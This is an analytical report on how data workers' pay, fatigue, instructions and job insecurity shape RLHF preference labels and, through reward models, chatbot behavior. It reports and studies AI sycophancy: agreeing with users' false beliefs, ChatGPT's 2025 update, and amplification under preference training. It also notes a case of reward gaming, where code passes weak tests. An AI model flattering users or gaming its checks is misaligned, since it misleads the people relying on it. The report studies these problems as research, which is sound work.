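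The harm is greater when the client wants independent human judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed some of its 410 annotators a model's suggested label before they chose their own. These annotators worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate models, some scores rose sharply because the labels were closer to the models' own answers. A worker who privately asks a chatbot which of two answers is better could cause the same problem without the client knowing.

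### Fear of rejection

On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejects a task pays nothing for it. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which other requesters use to decide who may do their tasks. Workers in Huang and colleagues' survey were frustrated by automatic or unexplained rejections because these gave them no way to improve.

When a question has no clear correct answer, raters who can be penalized for their answers are safest guessing what the requester wants. Suppose a vendor scores its raters by how often they agree with the majority, and a rater expects 70 percent of the others to prefer the more cheerful of two answers. If she prefers the plainer one and says so, she can expect to match a randomly chosen colleague only 30 percent of the time. Choosing the cheerful answer protects her score and has no downside for her. The agreement the client records then partly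 reflects raters' guesses about what other people would say.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, finds that the threat of non-payment pushes workers in poorer countries to suppress their own cultural judgments and give the answers that requesters seem to want. The review covers many kinds of research, much of it qualitative, so it is good evidence that workers do this but not of how many labels it changes.

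The strongest contrary evidence comes from a proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues. They guaranteed some workers payment for finding at least one mistake, which took almost no effort. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee, apparently because some fear of rejection made the others more careful.

The two findings are compatible. Fear makes people try harder to pass the check, which improves the work if the check rewards the truth. Whether a word is misspelled doesn't depend on the requester's opinion, but which answer is more polite may depend on it. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports a similar effect with rewards instead of threats. Workers gave the most accurate answers when their pay depended on predicting what their peers would answer. This scheme is useful for questions with a right answer, but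 in a survey of people's values it would encourage everyone to report the majority view.

### Distress and fatigue

Moderators' accounts of trauma are well documented. They are evidence that the work harms moderators, but not that it makes their labels less accurate. A distressed moderator might miss threats that have come to seem routine, or see threats where there are none. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the same person's decisions before and after heavy exposure to disturbing material, or assign similar people to different amounts of it.

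There is much less evidence on preference ranking. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under long-term strain may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that move on to practical help. They give a formal model of how this shift could reach the reward model, but acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labeling.

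They suggest that workers could carry distress from safety labeling into preference ranking, or that the ranking itself could cause distress when the prompts concern suicide or abuse. The first is at least possible, because some moderators also label data. But nobody outside the companies can easily tell which workers produced which preference labels, or what those workers had seen earlier that day.

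If the hypothesis is right, raters' choices should drift as they see more disturbing prompts, and the drift should occur mainly on emotional topics. A chatbot that is warm on every topic would be poor evidence for the hypothesis, because companies may make their chatbots warm on purpose.

Tiredness may also make labels less accurate. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Looking for the occasional abusive post among hundreds of harmless ones is a similar task, so accuracy may well fall over a long shift. Choosing between two answers is less like Mackworth's task, because every item needs a decision. Short experiments can't test for this decline. In one, people labeling entrances got more accurate with practice, but they finished in about five minutes, too soon to get tired.

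### Test questions and bonuses

Clients can check quality without relabeling everything. They mix in some items whose answers they already know, often called gold or golden questions, and score each worker on those. Workers can't tell which items are scored, so they have to be careful throughout to do well.

A handful of these questions is not enough to tell attentive workers from inattentive ones. Suppose an attentive worker gets 95 percent of them right, while an inattentive worker does equally well on 80 percent of the items but flips a coin on the rest, and so gets about 86 percent right overall. If the client uses ten test questions and requires nine correct answers, the attentive worker passes 91 percent of the time and the inattentive worker 58 percent. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 90, the inattentive worker passes only about one time in six, but the client pays for 100 answers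 it already had.

Preference labels are harder to test because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, they have no true answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends test pairs that have one clearly better answer but otherwise look like ordinary pairs. In the paper's model, the client pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the worker does well enough on the test pairs. In a trial on Prolific, the test pairs revealed people's behavior better than the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer.

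Test questions can also train workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* tested several standard methods on a task in which workers drew boxes around objects. Only visible test questions, which gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy, improved the results.

Monitoring can partly replace higher pay, as the efficiency-wage example shows. A vendor that catches careless work more often can get the same effort from workers who have less reason to keep the job. This probably explains how some offices combine low wages with accuracy targets of 98 or 99 percent. A client that buys simple image labels may therefore have no commercial reason to improve pay.

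But monitoring can't give workers time or knowledge they lack. The people who struggled with accented speech would have failed more tests without transcribing any better. Test pairs with an obvious winner measure only whether raters are paying attention, not how well they judge when both answers are plausible, which is when a client most needs a human opinion. Workers who fear the tests may also give the expected answer on every item that looks like a test.

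Munir and colleagues cite monitoring systems that go well beyond checking answers and track annotators' faces or brain activity. They argue that such surveillance makes the labels less truthful. That claim needs testing, but a worker who knows that software is measuring her concentration has good reason to look busy, whether or not she is thinking carefully.

### Culture, language and expertise

If labels from one country match a client's answer key less often than labels from another, the client can't conclude from this alone that worse working conditions are the cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources of problems with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. Tired or hurried people make more errors, but rest won't clarify an ambiguous guideline, reveal a plant's species in a blurred photograph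 or make two people share a sense of humor.

Preferences can be unstable even without pressure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91 percent of the swaps went unnoticed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, which changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been tired or careless, but Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, and higher wages would not prevent that.

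Knowledge of a place can affect label quality more than working conditions do. Munir and colleagues cite research in which people from a region flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders considered them representative. A well-paid outsider would probably have made the same mistake. The review also cites work in which volunteers labeled specialized material more accurately than paid workers did, perhaps because they cared about the subject or knew more about it.

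To isolate the effect of working conditions, researchers would have to give people with similar backgrounds the same task and vary only the pay, hours or instructions. The pay experiments come close because they assigned people at random. Ho, Yin and their colleagues tested only workers in the United States, which removed most differences between countries. But a one-dollar bonus might have a very different effect in Nairobi, where it could be worth most of an hour's wages.

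### The strength of the evidence

The evidence is strongest for instructions, which had a large effect in a randomized experiment. Accuracy bonuses have the next strongest evidence, with randomized experiments showing that they help when effort matters and fail when it doesn't. The evidence for a higher basic wage is weaker because the results conflict and no experiment covered here followed people in a real job for months. The evidence on fear of rejection is about as strong as that on wages. Fear of rejection clearly changes behavior, but it can make labels better or worse depending on the task. There is a convincing explanation of how piece rates and time pressure could affect labels, but less direct evidence that they do. The effect of distress on preference labels is still a hypothesis, though its effect on workers is reason enough to act.

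Clearer guidelines are the best-supported way to improve labels, and no labor code requires them. This complicates the argument that protecting workers protects AI models, because a client could write excellent instructions, test its workers often and still send the work to the country with the weakest protections. In *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), Laux and colleagues argue that developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions, but their experiment supports the case for instructions much more strongly than the case for pay.

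None of these studies links a country's labor law to the accuracy of its labels. They vary payments or instructions on a platform, not legal limits on hours or rules on dismissal. Comparing Karnataka and Haryana could test the link, since only Haryana lengthened its working day. A vendor with offices in both states could compare the scores of staff on the same project, using the same test questions, before and after the change. If accuracy fell in Haryana but not in Karnataka, and only in teams that began working longer days, that would be the first good sign that a weaker law had produced worse labels. Vendors already collect such scores but have little reason to publish them.

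## How errors in human feedback reach the trained model

If worse conditions lead to worse labels, the harm to the model depends on the kind of mistake. Random errors differ from worker to worker, so a client can remove most of them by buying more labels and averaging the results. Averaging does not remove a bias that many workers share, and training can amplify it.

### From labels to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to workers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

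chance that a worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The predicted chance that a worker will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances fit the workers' choices as closely as possible. Clients often buy only one label per pair, so the reward model has to learn from patterns across many pairs, such as correct answers usually beating wrong ones.

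The formula treats every label as an honest judgment. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption by multiplying the score difference by the worker's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true difference is 2, a worker picks the better answer 88 percent of the time at full effort, 73 percent at half effort, and 50 percent at no effort.

### The price of random errors

Suppose workers flip labels at random at a rate e, so that they record the opposite of what a careful worker would have chosen. If a careful worker would choose A with probability p, the share of labels that favor A is

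(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A worker who flips a coin on half the items has an error rate of 25 percent, because half of those guesses are right. A worker who flips a coin on a tenth of the items has an error rate of 5 percent.

If 60 percent of careful workers would choose A, A's share is 10 points above an even split. Random errors that flip a fraction e of the labels multiply this margin by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to tell a small margin from chance is proportional to one over the margin squared, so the errors multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2e)².

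| Error rate | What remains of a 10-point lead | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 5 points | 4 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times |

A client needs about 3.2 times as many labels when the error rate is 25 percent as when it is 5 percent. The less accurate labels therefore save money only if each costs less than about 31 percent of the price of a more accurate one.

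A smaller rise in errors is enough to cancel a smaller saving. A client that pays 10 percent less per label in a cheaper host country loses the whole saving if the error rate rises from 5 percent to about 7.3 percent. The risk of such losses is probably the best commercial argument for decent working conditions, but it only works if the client notices the rise in errors. To have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, the client would need each vendor's staff to answer about 1,700 test questions.

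The calculation applies to close comparisons. If 95 percent of people prefer A, a few labels will be enough to show that preference, even when some workers are careless.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a similar rule for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. They proved a limit on how far a model trained with their corrected version of DPO falls short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant as the error rate e rises takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as would be needed without errors.

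### How much error a reward model tolerates

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic, are noisy. If all the noisy labels were random errors, a developer would need about 20 times as many labels as it would from workers who made no errors.

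But much of this noise may be honest disagreement. If three quarters of people prefer one answer in every pair and nobody makes a mistake, two randomly chosen people will agree only 62.5 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' labels about 63 percent of the time, so honest disagreement alone could explain a rate that low. The same paper reports that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, which could reflect either honest disagreement or workers struggling with hard questions.

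Wu tested the effect of errors by swapping a share of the HH-RLHF labels at random and training two reward models on the resulting data. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33 percent. But accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped.

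Wu then had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to choose the best. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, even though the scores of its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from. Because the swapped labels carried no useful signal, its scores also depended more on answer length than those of a model trained on the original labels.

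Errors did far more damage on close pairs, those with similar scores. When Wu swapped labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model was almost as unreliable as one trained on pure noise. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Tired or hurried workers presumably slip most often on close pairs, so their mistakes may do more harm than their error rate suggests.

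*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a gentler decline. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84 percent without added noise to 80 percent when a quarter of the training labels were random and 76 percent when half were. Making half the labels random is much milder than swapping half of them, because some random labels are correct by chance.

These results partly support those who doubt that working conditions affect model quality. A client's labels could become a fair amount less accurate with little change in its benchmark scores. Wu's results suggest that the benchmarks can miss real damage, but a client that looks only at benchmarks would still have no reason to pay more.

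### Why a shared bias is worse

Suppose 55 percent of workers truly prefer answer A, but a shared pressure, such as a belief that the client wants the more cheerful answer, lowers the chance that any one label favors A to 45 percent. If the client takes a majority vote, buying more labels makes the result more likely to contradict what most workers prefer.

| Number of labels | Majority is right without the pressure | Majority is right with the pressure |
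|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 1,001 labels, the majority is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time, yet the client has every reason to trust it. Random errors can't cause this, because even at an error rate of 25 percent, A would get 52.5 percent of the labels, and the majority would be right in a large enough sample.

A reward model can learn that cheerful answers earn higher scores in general if the same pressure affects thousands of different pairs, even though it rarely has 1,001 labels for any one pair. However, a tilt of ten points is large. A smaller one would reverse the result only where opinion was already almost evenly split.

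### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to their hypothesis that raters under long-term strain come to prefer immediately comforting answers. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer's score also depends on the rater's state. A rater might score practical advice lower when distressed than when calm. The reward model is trained without information about who was distressed, so it fits one set of scores to ratings from both states.

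In one of the paper's examples, raters under strain produce a fifth of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer over the practical one. This raises the overall share of labels favoring the comforting answer by three points, say from 50 to 53 percent. The reward model then scores that answer 0.12 higher than the practical one.

Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behavior. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a difference in scores changes its answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12 / penalty). If the penalty is 0.1, the odds more than triple, and a chatbot that gave each answer half the time before training gives the comforting one 77 percent of the time afterward.

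The same calculation holds for an honest preference of 53 to 47. RLHF is supposed to amplify such a preference, so that the chatbot gives the preferred answer more often. But the procedure can't separate what people value from how they happened to feel at work, so it amplifies both.

Sharing offices and schedules can also make raters' judgments correlated. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels then contain only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. This makes the tilt harder to measure but doesn't change its size. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among RLHF raters.

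Only companies with records on individual raters could directly test whether raters' choices drift as they see more disturbing content. The other predictions are that a chatbot shaped by strained raters will spend longer comforting a distressed user before offering practical help, and will be less likely to answer a borderline message about suicide with a stock refusal. Chatbots trained with different groups of raters should also differ most on such emotional topics.

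The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each chatbot answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early comforting language appears in an answer and the ratio of comforting sentences to practical suggestions.

A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model. An AI model supplied the preference ratings for Tülu's newly generated answers, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect of human strain. Even a positive result from the full audit would not show that strain was the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from RLHF raters.

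### How training amplifies agreement

The evidence is better for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when raters' preferences would increase it. They consider pairs of answers in which one endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement, which is the score difference under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the average across pairs is positive, the reward model favors agreement, and a little training the chatbot to score higher on it makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

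Because the average uses log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 55 percent of the time on nine of ten pairs, but only 5 percent of the time on the tenth, where the flattery is dangerous. The average is −0.11, so the reward model scores correction above flattery even though raters usually lean the other way. If hurried raters missed the danger and chose flattery 20 percent of the time on the tenth pair, the average would rise to +0.04. Carelessness on a few important items could therefore reverse which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

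Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They added a user's false belief to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

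The experiment supports their account of amplification but does not show why raters might favor agreement. Raters may find agreement kinder or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. If so, ordinary users would be a worse source of feedback than paid raters who judge other people's conversations.

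In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later said that several changes may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings came from customers rather than data workers, so poor working conditions could not have biased them.

Sycophancy may also begin before training on human feedback. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, from early pretraining (when a model learns to predict text) to release. They gave each model a short moral story with a verdict already in place, then had the user disagree without offering new evidence. Most models gave in to the user before the later stages of training, which include preference training. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, the tendency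 rose sharply when developers added instruction-style text to the data. Later training raised it in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 percentage points.

But the later training stages largely determined which questions a model gave way on, and two models built from the same base often gave way on different ones. Preference training therefore seems to change where an existing weakness appears more than it creates a new one. Some of these models learned from AI-generated preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about human raters.

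### Overused words

Chatbots' frequent use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" has become the popular example of data workers' influence. Some writers have suggested that these words are more common in the English of African workers who rated early chatbots, but follow-up research has not confirmed this.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback could explain why language models overuse certain words. They gave the first halves of almost 10,000 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, one with preference training and one without, and asked each to continue the text. The version with preference training used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other. Of 32 words that researchers had already identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were also more common in its output.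 The two versions differ in other ways, including training on how to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had more of the words that the trained model favored. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, which left 4,039 choices. In 52.4 percent of these, participants chose the abstract with more of the favored words.

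Even a preference that small could matter, because training with the same penalty of 0.1 could turn an even split between two styles into 72 to 28. But the statistical evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between texts, but they compared its result with zero instead of 50 percent. Their figures imply a margin of about 1.5 standard errors over an even split, short of the usual threshold for significance.

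The study also doesn't test the popular explanation. Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" and 20 other words because people had begun to dislike them. Participants chose abstracts with "nuanced" only 46.6 percent of the time. The study had no comparison group in Europe or North America, so it can't show that African raters like these words more than anyone else does. It also doesn't test the effect of low pay, because participants earned an average of $15 an hour, far more than most data workers. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the rushed task would be responsible, and workers in any country might do the same.

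*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that RLHF also makes models overuse sentences that reject one description to offer another, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the research on words. These habits also change quickly. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate."

A more recent case shows that a company can create such a habit without raters. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to conversations that did not use the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data. This evidence is stronger than any available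 for "delve," because OpenAI could inspect the reward.

### What developers can detect and correct

Random errors are the easiest to correct. Chowdhury and colleagues adjust DPO for an estimated rate of randomly flipped labels, and in their experiments the adjusted version performed better with noisy labels than ordinary DPO. *CleanRM* (2026) allows the error rate to differ from item to item and uses a few clean labels to correct the reward model. Both approaches need either a reliable estimate of the error rate or a reliable set of clean labels. If the people who supply the clean labels share the other workers' bias, the correction will preserve it.

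Developers can also target a known bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from answers that endorse a user's false belief, just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test this exact penalty, but they cite experiments in which a similar one worked. The method requires software that reliably recognizes agreement, even when an answer only hints at it, which is difficult. The developer must also know about the bias. OpenAI looked for the word "goblin" because users had complained about the model's manner and a researcher had noticed the word, but few people would notice that a chatbot comforts users slightly too long.

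The standard check on a reward model measures how well it predicts labels held out from training. This check can favor the wrong model when workers share a bias. In the example where pressure lowers A's share from 55 to 45 percent, a reward model that correctly scores A higher matches only 45 percent of the held-out labels. A model that has learned the bias matches 55 percent, so the developer would choose it.

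Agreement among workers has the same weakness. Munir and colleagues found that projects often select annotators partly because they rarely disagree with others, and that statistical methods can mistake real differences of opinion for error. A worker who resists the common pressure and keeps choosing A will look unreliable. If the vendor removes her, the remaining labels will agree more but be less accurate.

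Wu found that statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10 percent of labels were swapped, but the tests required either training several models or having a set of labels known to be clean. Developers normally don't have such a set. A client could create one by having a second group of people with similar backgrounds judge the same kinds of pairs under the same guidelines, but with more time and no penalty for disagreeing.

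Such a test would be cheap. About 390 labels from each group would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference between them, and about 4,400 from each would usually be enough to detect a three-point difference. At a dollar a label, the larger test would cost less than $9,000. The client would need more labels if coworkers tend to judge alike.

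## How much training feedback still comes from low-wage workers

A careless or biased label matters only if a developer trains on it, and developers now also get feedback from other sources. AI models judge many answers, programs check others, and specialists, often in richer countries, assess work that general raters cannot. Nobody outside the companies knows how much feedback comes from each source, because the leading developers publish very little about their raters.

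### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, including data, computing power and labor. A developer gets the point for labor practices if it states what its data workers earn, names any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describes their protections. It also gets the point if it says it doesn't know.

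OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, gives the company's answer on human data sources, instructions and working conditions as "Not disclosed." In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company said it used its own teams and various outside vendors, but that further details were proprietary. Anthropic has wellbeing standards for crowdwork vendors but did not disclose pay, so it did not earn the point either. At least one developer scored all 34, so fuller disclosure is possible.

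Those scores are for models from 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, says that workers on data platforms still help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." (Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into harmful behavior.) The card's section on these workers doesn't give their number, countries or pay. It nearly repeats the company's statement about Claude 4, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic buys more or fewer human labels than before.

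### AI judges that follow written principles

A developer can replace many of workers' preference labels with AI feedback. The developer writes down principles, for example that an answer should admit uncertainty. A model reads these principles along with a question and two possible answers, then picks the answer that follows the principles better. These choices train the reward model in the same way as workers' choices.

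In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judged which answers were less harmful, but people still judged which were more helpful. Anthropic now trains its models toward a longer written constitution. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 included material generated by other models, and that Anthropic disclosed little about its methods.

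AI feedback still depends on people, who write the principles and decide what to do when those principles conflict. Developers also need human judgments to check the AI judge, which is usually a chatbot trained on earlier human feedback. If hurried raters supply those judgments, a developer might adjust a good judge to match them.

### Rewards from a program

For mathematics and code, a program can often score the model's answers, without the fatigue or preference for a cheerful tone that can affect human raters. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem, a program tests each one, and training makes the kinds of solution that passed more likely. In mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with a known one, or a proof checker can verify every step.

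People still write many of the problems and tests, and their mistakes affect the reward. If a test uses only positive numbers, it will reward code that fails on negative ones. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

This work can also be insecure. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* describes contributors who write hard questions for models and earn nothing if the model answers quickly, even if they spent an hour on the question.

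Most other subjects have no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026) explains that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on a substitute, paying professionals to write detailed criteria for judging work in their field, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. On one project, several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and each task took hours. An AI judge can then apply these criteria to any number of new answers.

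Program-checked rewards probably reduce the share of training feedback that comes from people more than they reduce human influence on a chatbot's values. No program can determine whether an answer is too flattering or whether it comforts a distressed user for too long. A developer could therefore get most of its feedback from programs and still rely on people, or on AI judges that imitate them, for the judgments that matter most to alignment.

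### The market for specialists

As chatbots improved, rating them required more knowledge. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of medical advice, which only someone with medical training can judge well. Scale AI began with large numbers of contractors labeling text and images, and later recruited better-paid people with doctorates or nursing degrees. OpenAI said it was already reducing its work with Scale before Meta invested in Scale, because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

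Other companies made similar changes. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data labelers to focus on specialists, and Scale dismissed a team of generalist contractors a month later.

Specialist pay ranges from $15 an hour for beginners to over $500 for some experts, according to Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025), though these figures come from a recruiting company's blog. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the higher-paid workers as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many may need the money too much to bargain for better terms.

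People in poorer countries often have the education for specialist work but can't get it. Mushro writes that platforms reserve valuable tasks, such as writing out step-by-step reasoning, for workers with existing credentials or links to a company. The growth of specialist work therefore moves some feedback to richer countries, even when people in poorer ones could do it equally well.

### What lower-wage countries still supply

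Image and video annotation is the best-documented kind of data work that remains in poorer countries. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, quotes a Kenyan labeler who outlined wounds in photographs of dead people to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Workers in Nairobi also labeled footage from Meta's smart glasses until Meta's contract with Sama ended in 2026.

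Low-wage workers also still moderate content. Meta's moderators in Kenya and Ghana have taken legal action over their working conditions. Their decisions probably have little influence on how a chatbot talks.

The evidence on safety labeling is older, and the best-known case is still Sama's work for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. More recent accounts come from US lawsuits against Scale, in which workers allege they had to discuss topics such as poisoning and suicide with a chatbot. Scale told AFP that it warns workers about such topics and lets them stop at any time. The lawsuits suggest that some of this work now takes place in rich countries, but they don't show how much remains in poor ones.

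Speaking a regional language gives some workers an advantage. Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for Malay speakers, biologists, and people who can code in Spanish. That is far above the usual pay for simple labeling, although an advertised rate doesn't guarantee steady work.

People also still rate ordinary conversations. A former journalist described in a 凤凰网 article took a job at the data company Mercor assessing whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. She had found Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, so the work of rating ordinary conversations probably doesn't always go to the lowest-paid workers.

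Mushro reports a shortage of low-skilled work in Latin America and attributes it partly to developers wanting smaller, better datasets. Half of the 30 annotators she surveyed said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. A Venezuelan living in Colombia told AFP that she used five platforms and earned 5 to 25 cents a task. Neither account shows how many of these tasks were preference labels.

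### Insecure work in the United States

Moving the work to a rich country does not necessarily make it secure. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and conducted 15 interviews for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

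Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

Two other findings relate more directly to label quality. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with a time estimate said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for. The experiment on building entrances suggests that poor training may harm the labels more than low pay does. But the survey relied on workers' own judgments and did not measure how accurate their work was. A union helped run the survey, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

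Mercor's contractors had similarly insecure jobs. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that in November 2025 the company told thousands of them that a project for Meta, called Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes." At its peak, more than 5,000 people worked on the project, on tasks such as ranking model outputs. They had expected it to last until the end of the year.

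Mercor soon offered them a similar project at $16 an hour, down 24 percent from $21. According to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), the original work involved analyzing videos for Instagram and Facebook. One contractor who accepted said the tasks were the same and most workers could not afford a boycott. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" without specifying what was wrong, and said it had always described the work as temporary.

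| Workers | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Egyptian platform workers, average | $1.22 |
| US data workers, median | $15 |
| Mercor's replacement project | $16 |
| Outlier's advertised specialist work | $30 to $50 |
| Mercor's stated average | $95 |

Mercor's average pay of $95 an hour may give the wrong impression of what its contractors take home. The company said it paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, or roughly $50 each. At that rate, $50 is about half an hour of work, so many contractors presumably had no work on a typical day.

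Mercor was able to cut pay without any host government weakening a law. Its workers had few good alternatives, which fits the finding that people on Mechanical Turk rarely leave when pay falls. The US union study describes a race to the bottom in both rich and poor countries. That is convincing for insecurity and unpaid waiting, but less so for pay, since the US median is about 12 times the Egyptian average. Foreign competition may also hold down American pay. Google dropped Appen after its US raters won a raise, which would fit that explanation, though nobody has shown that the work went abroad.

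Mercor's pay cut could also help researchers test how pay affects quality. Some people apparently did the same tasks at $21 and then at $16, so Mercor could compare their accuracy before and after the cut, although those who refused the lower rate would be missing from the second group. In the earlier puzzle experiment, a sudden cut did more harm than steady low pay.

### Fewer labels or more influential ones

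These changes could mean that low-wage workers' conditions are becoming less important for alignment. If low-wage raters once supplied nearly all of a developer's feedback and now supply 5 percent, even a strong bias among them might have little effect on its models. Better conditions would then do little to improve the models, though they would still matter to the workers.

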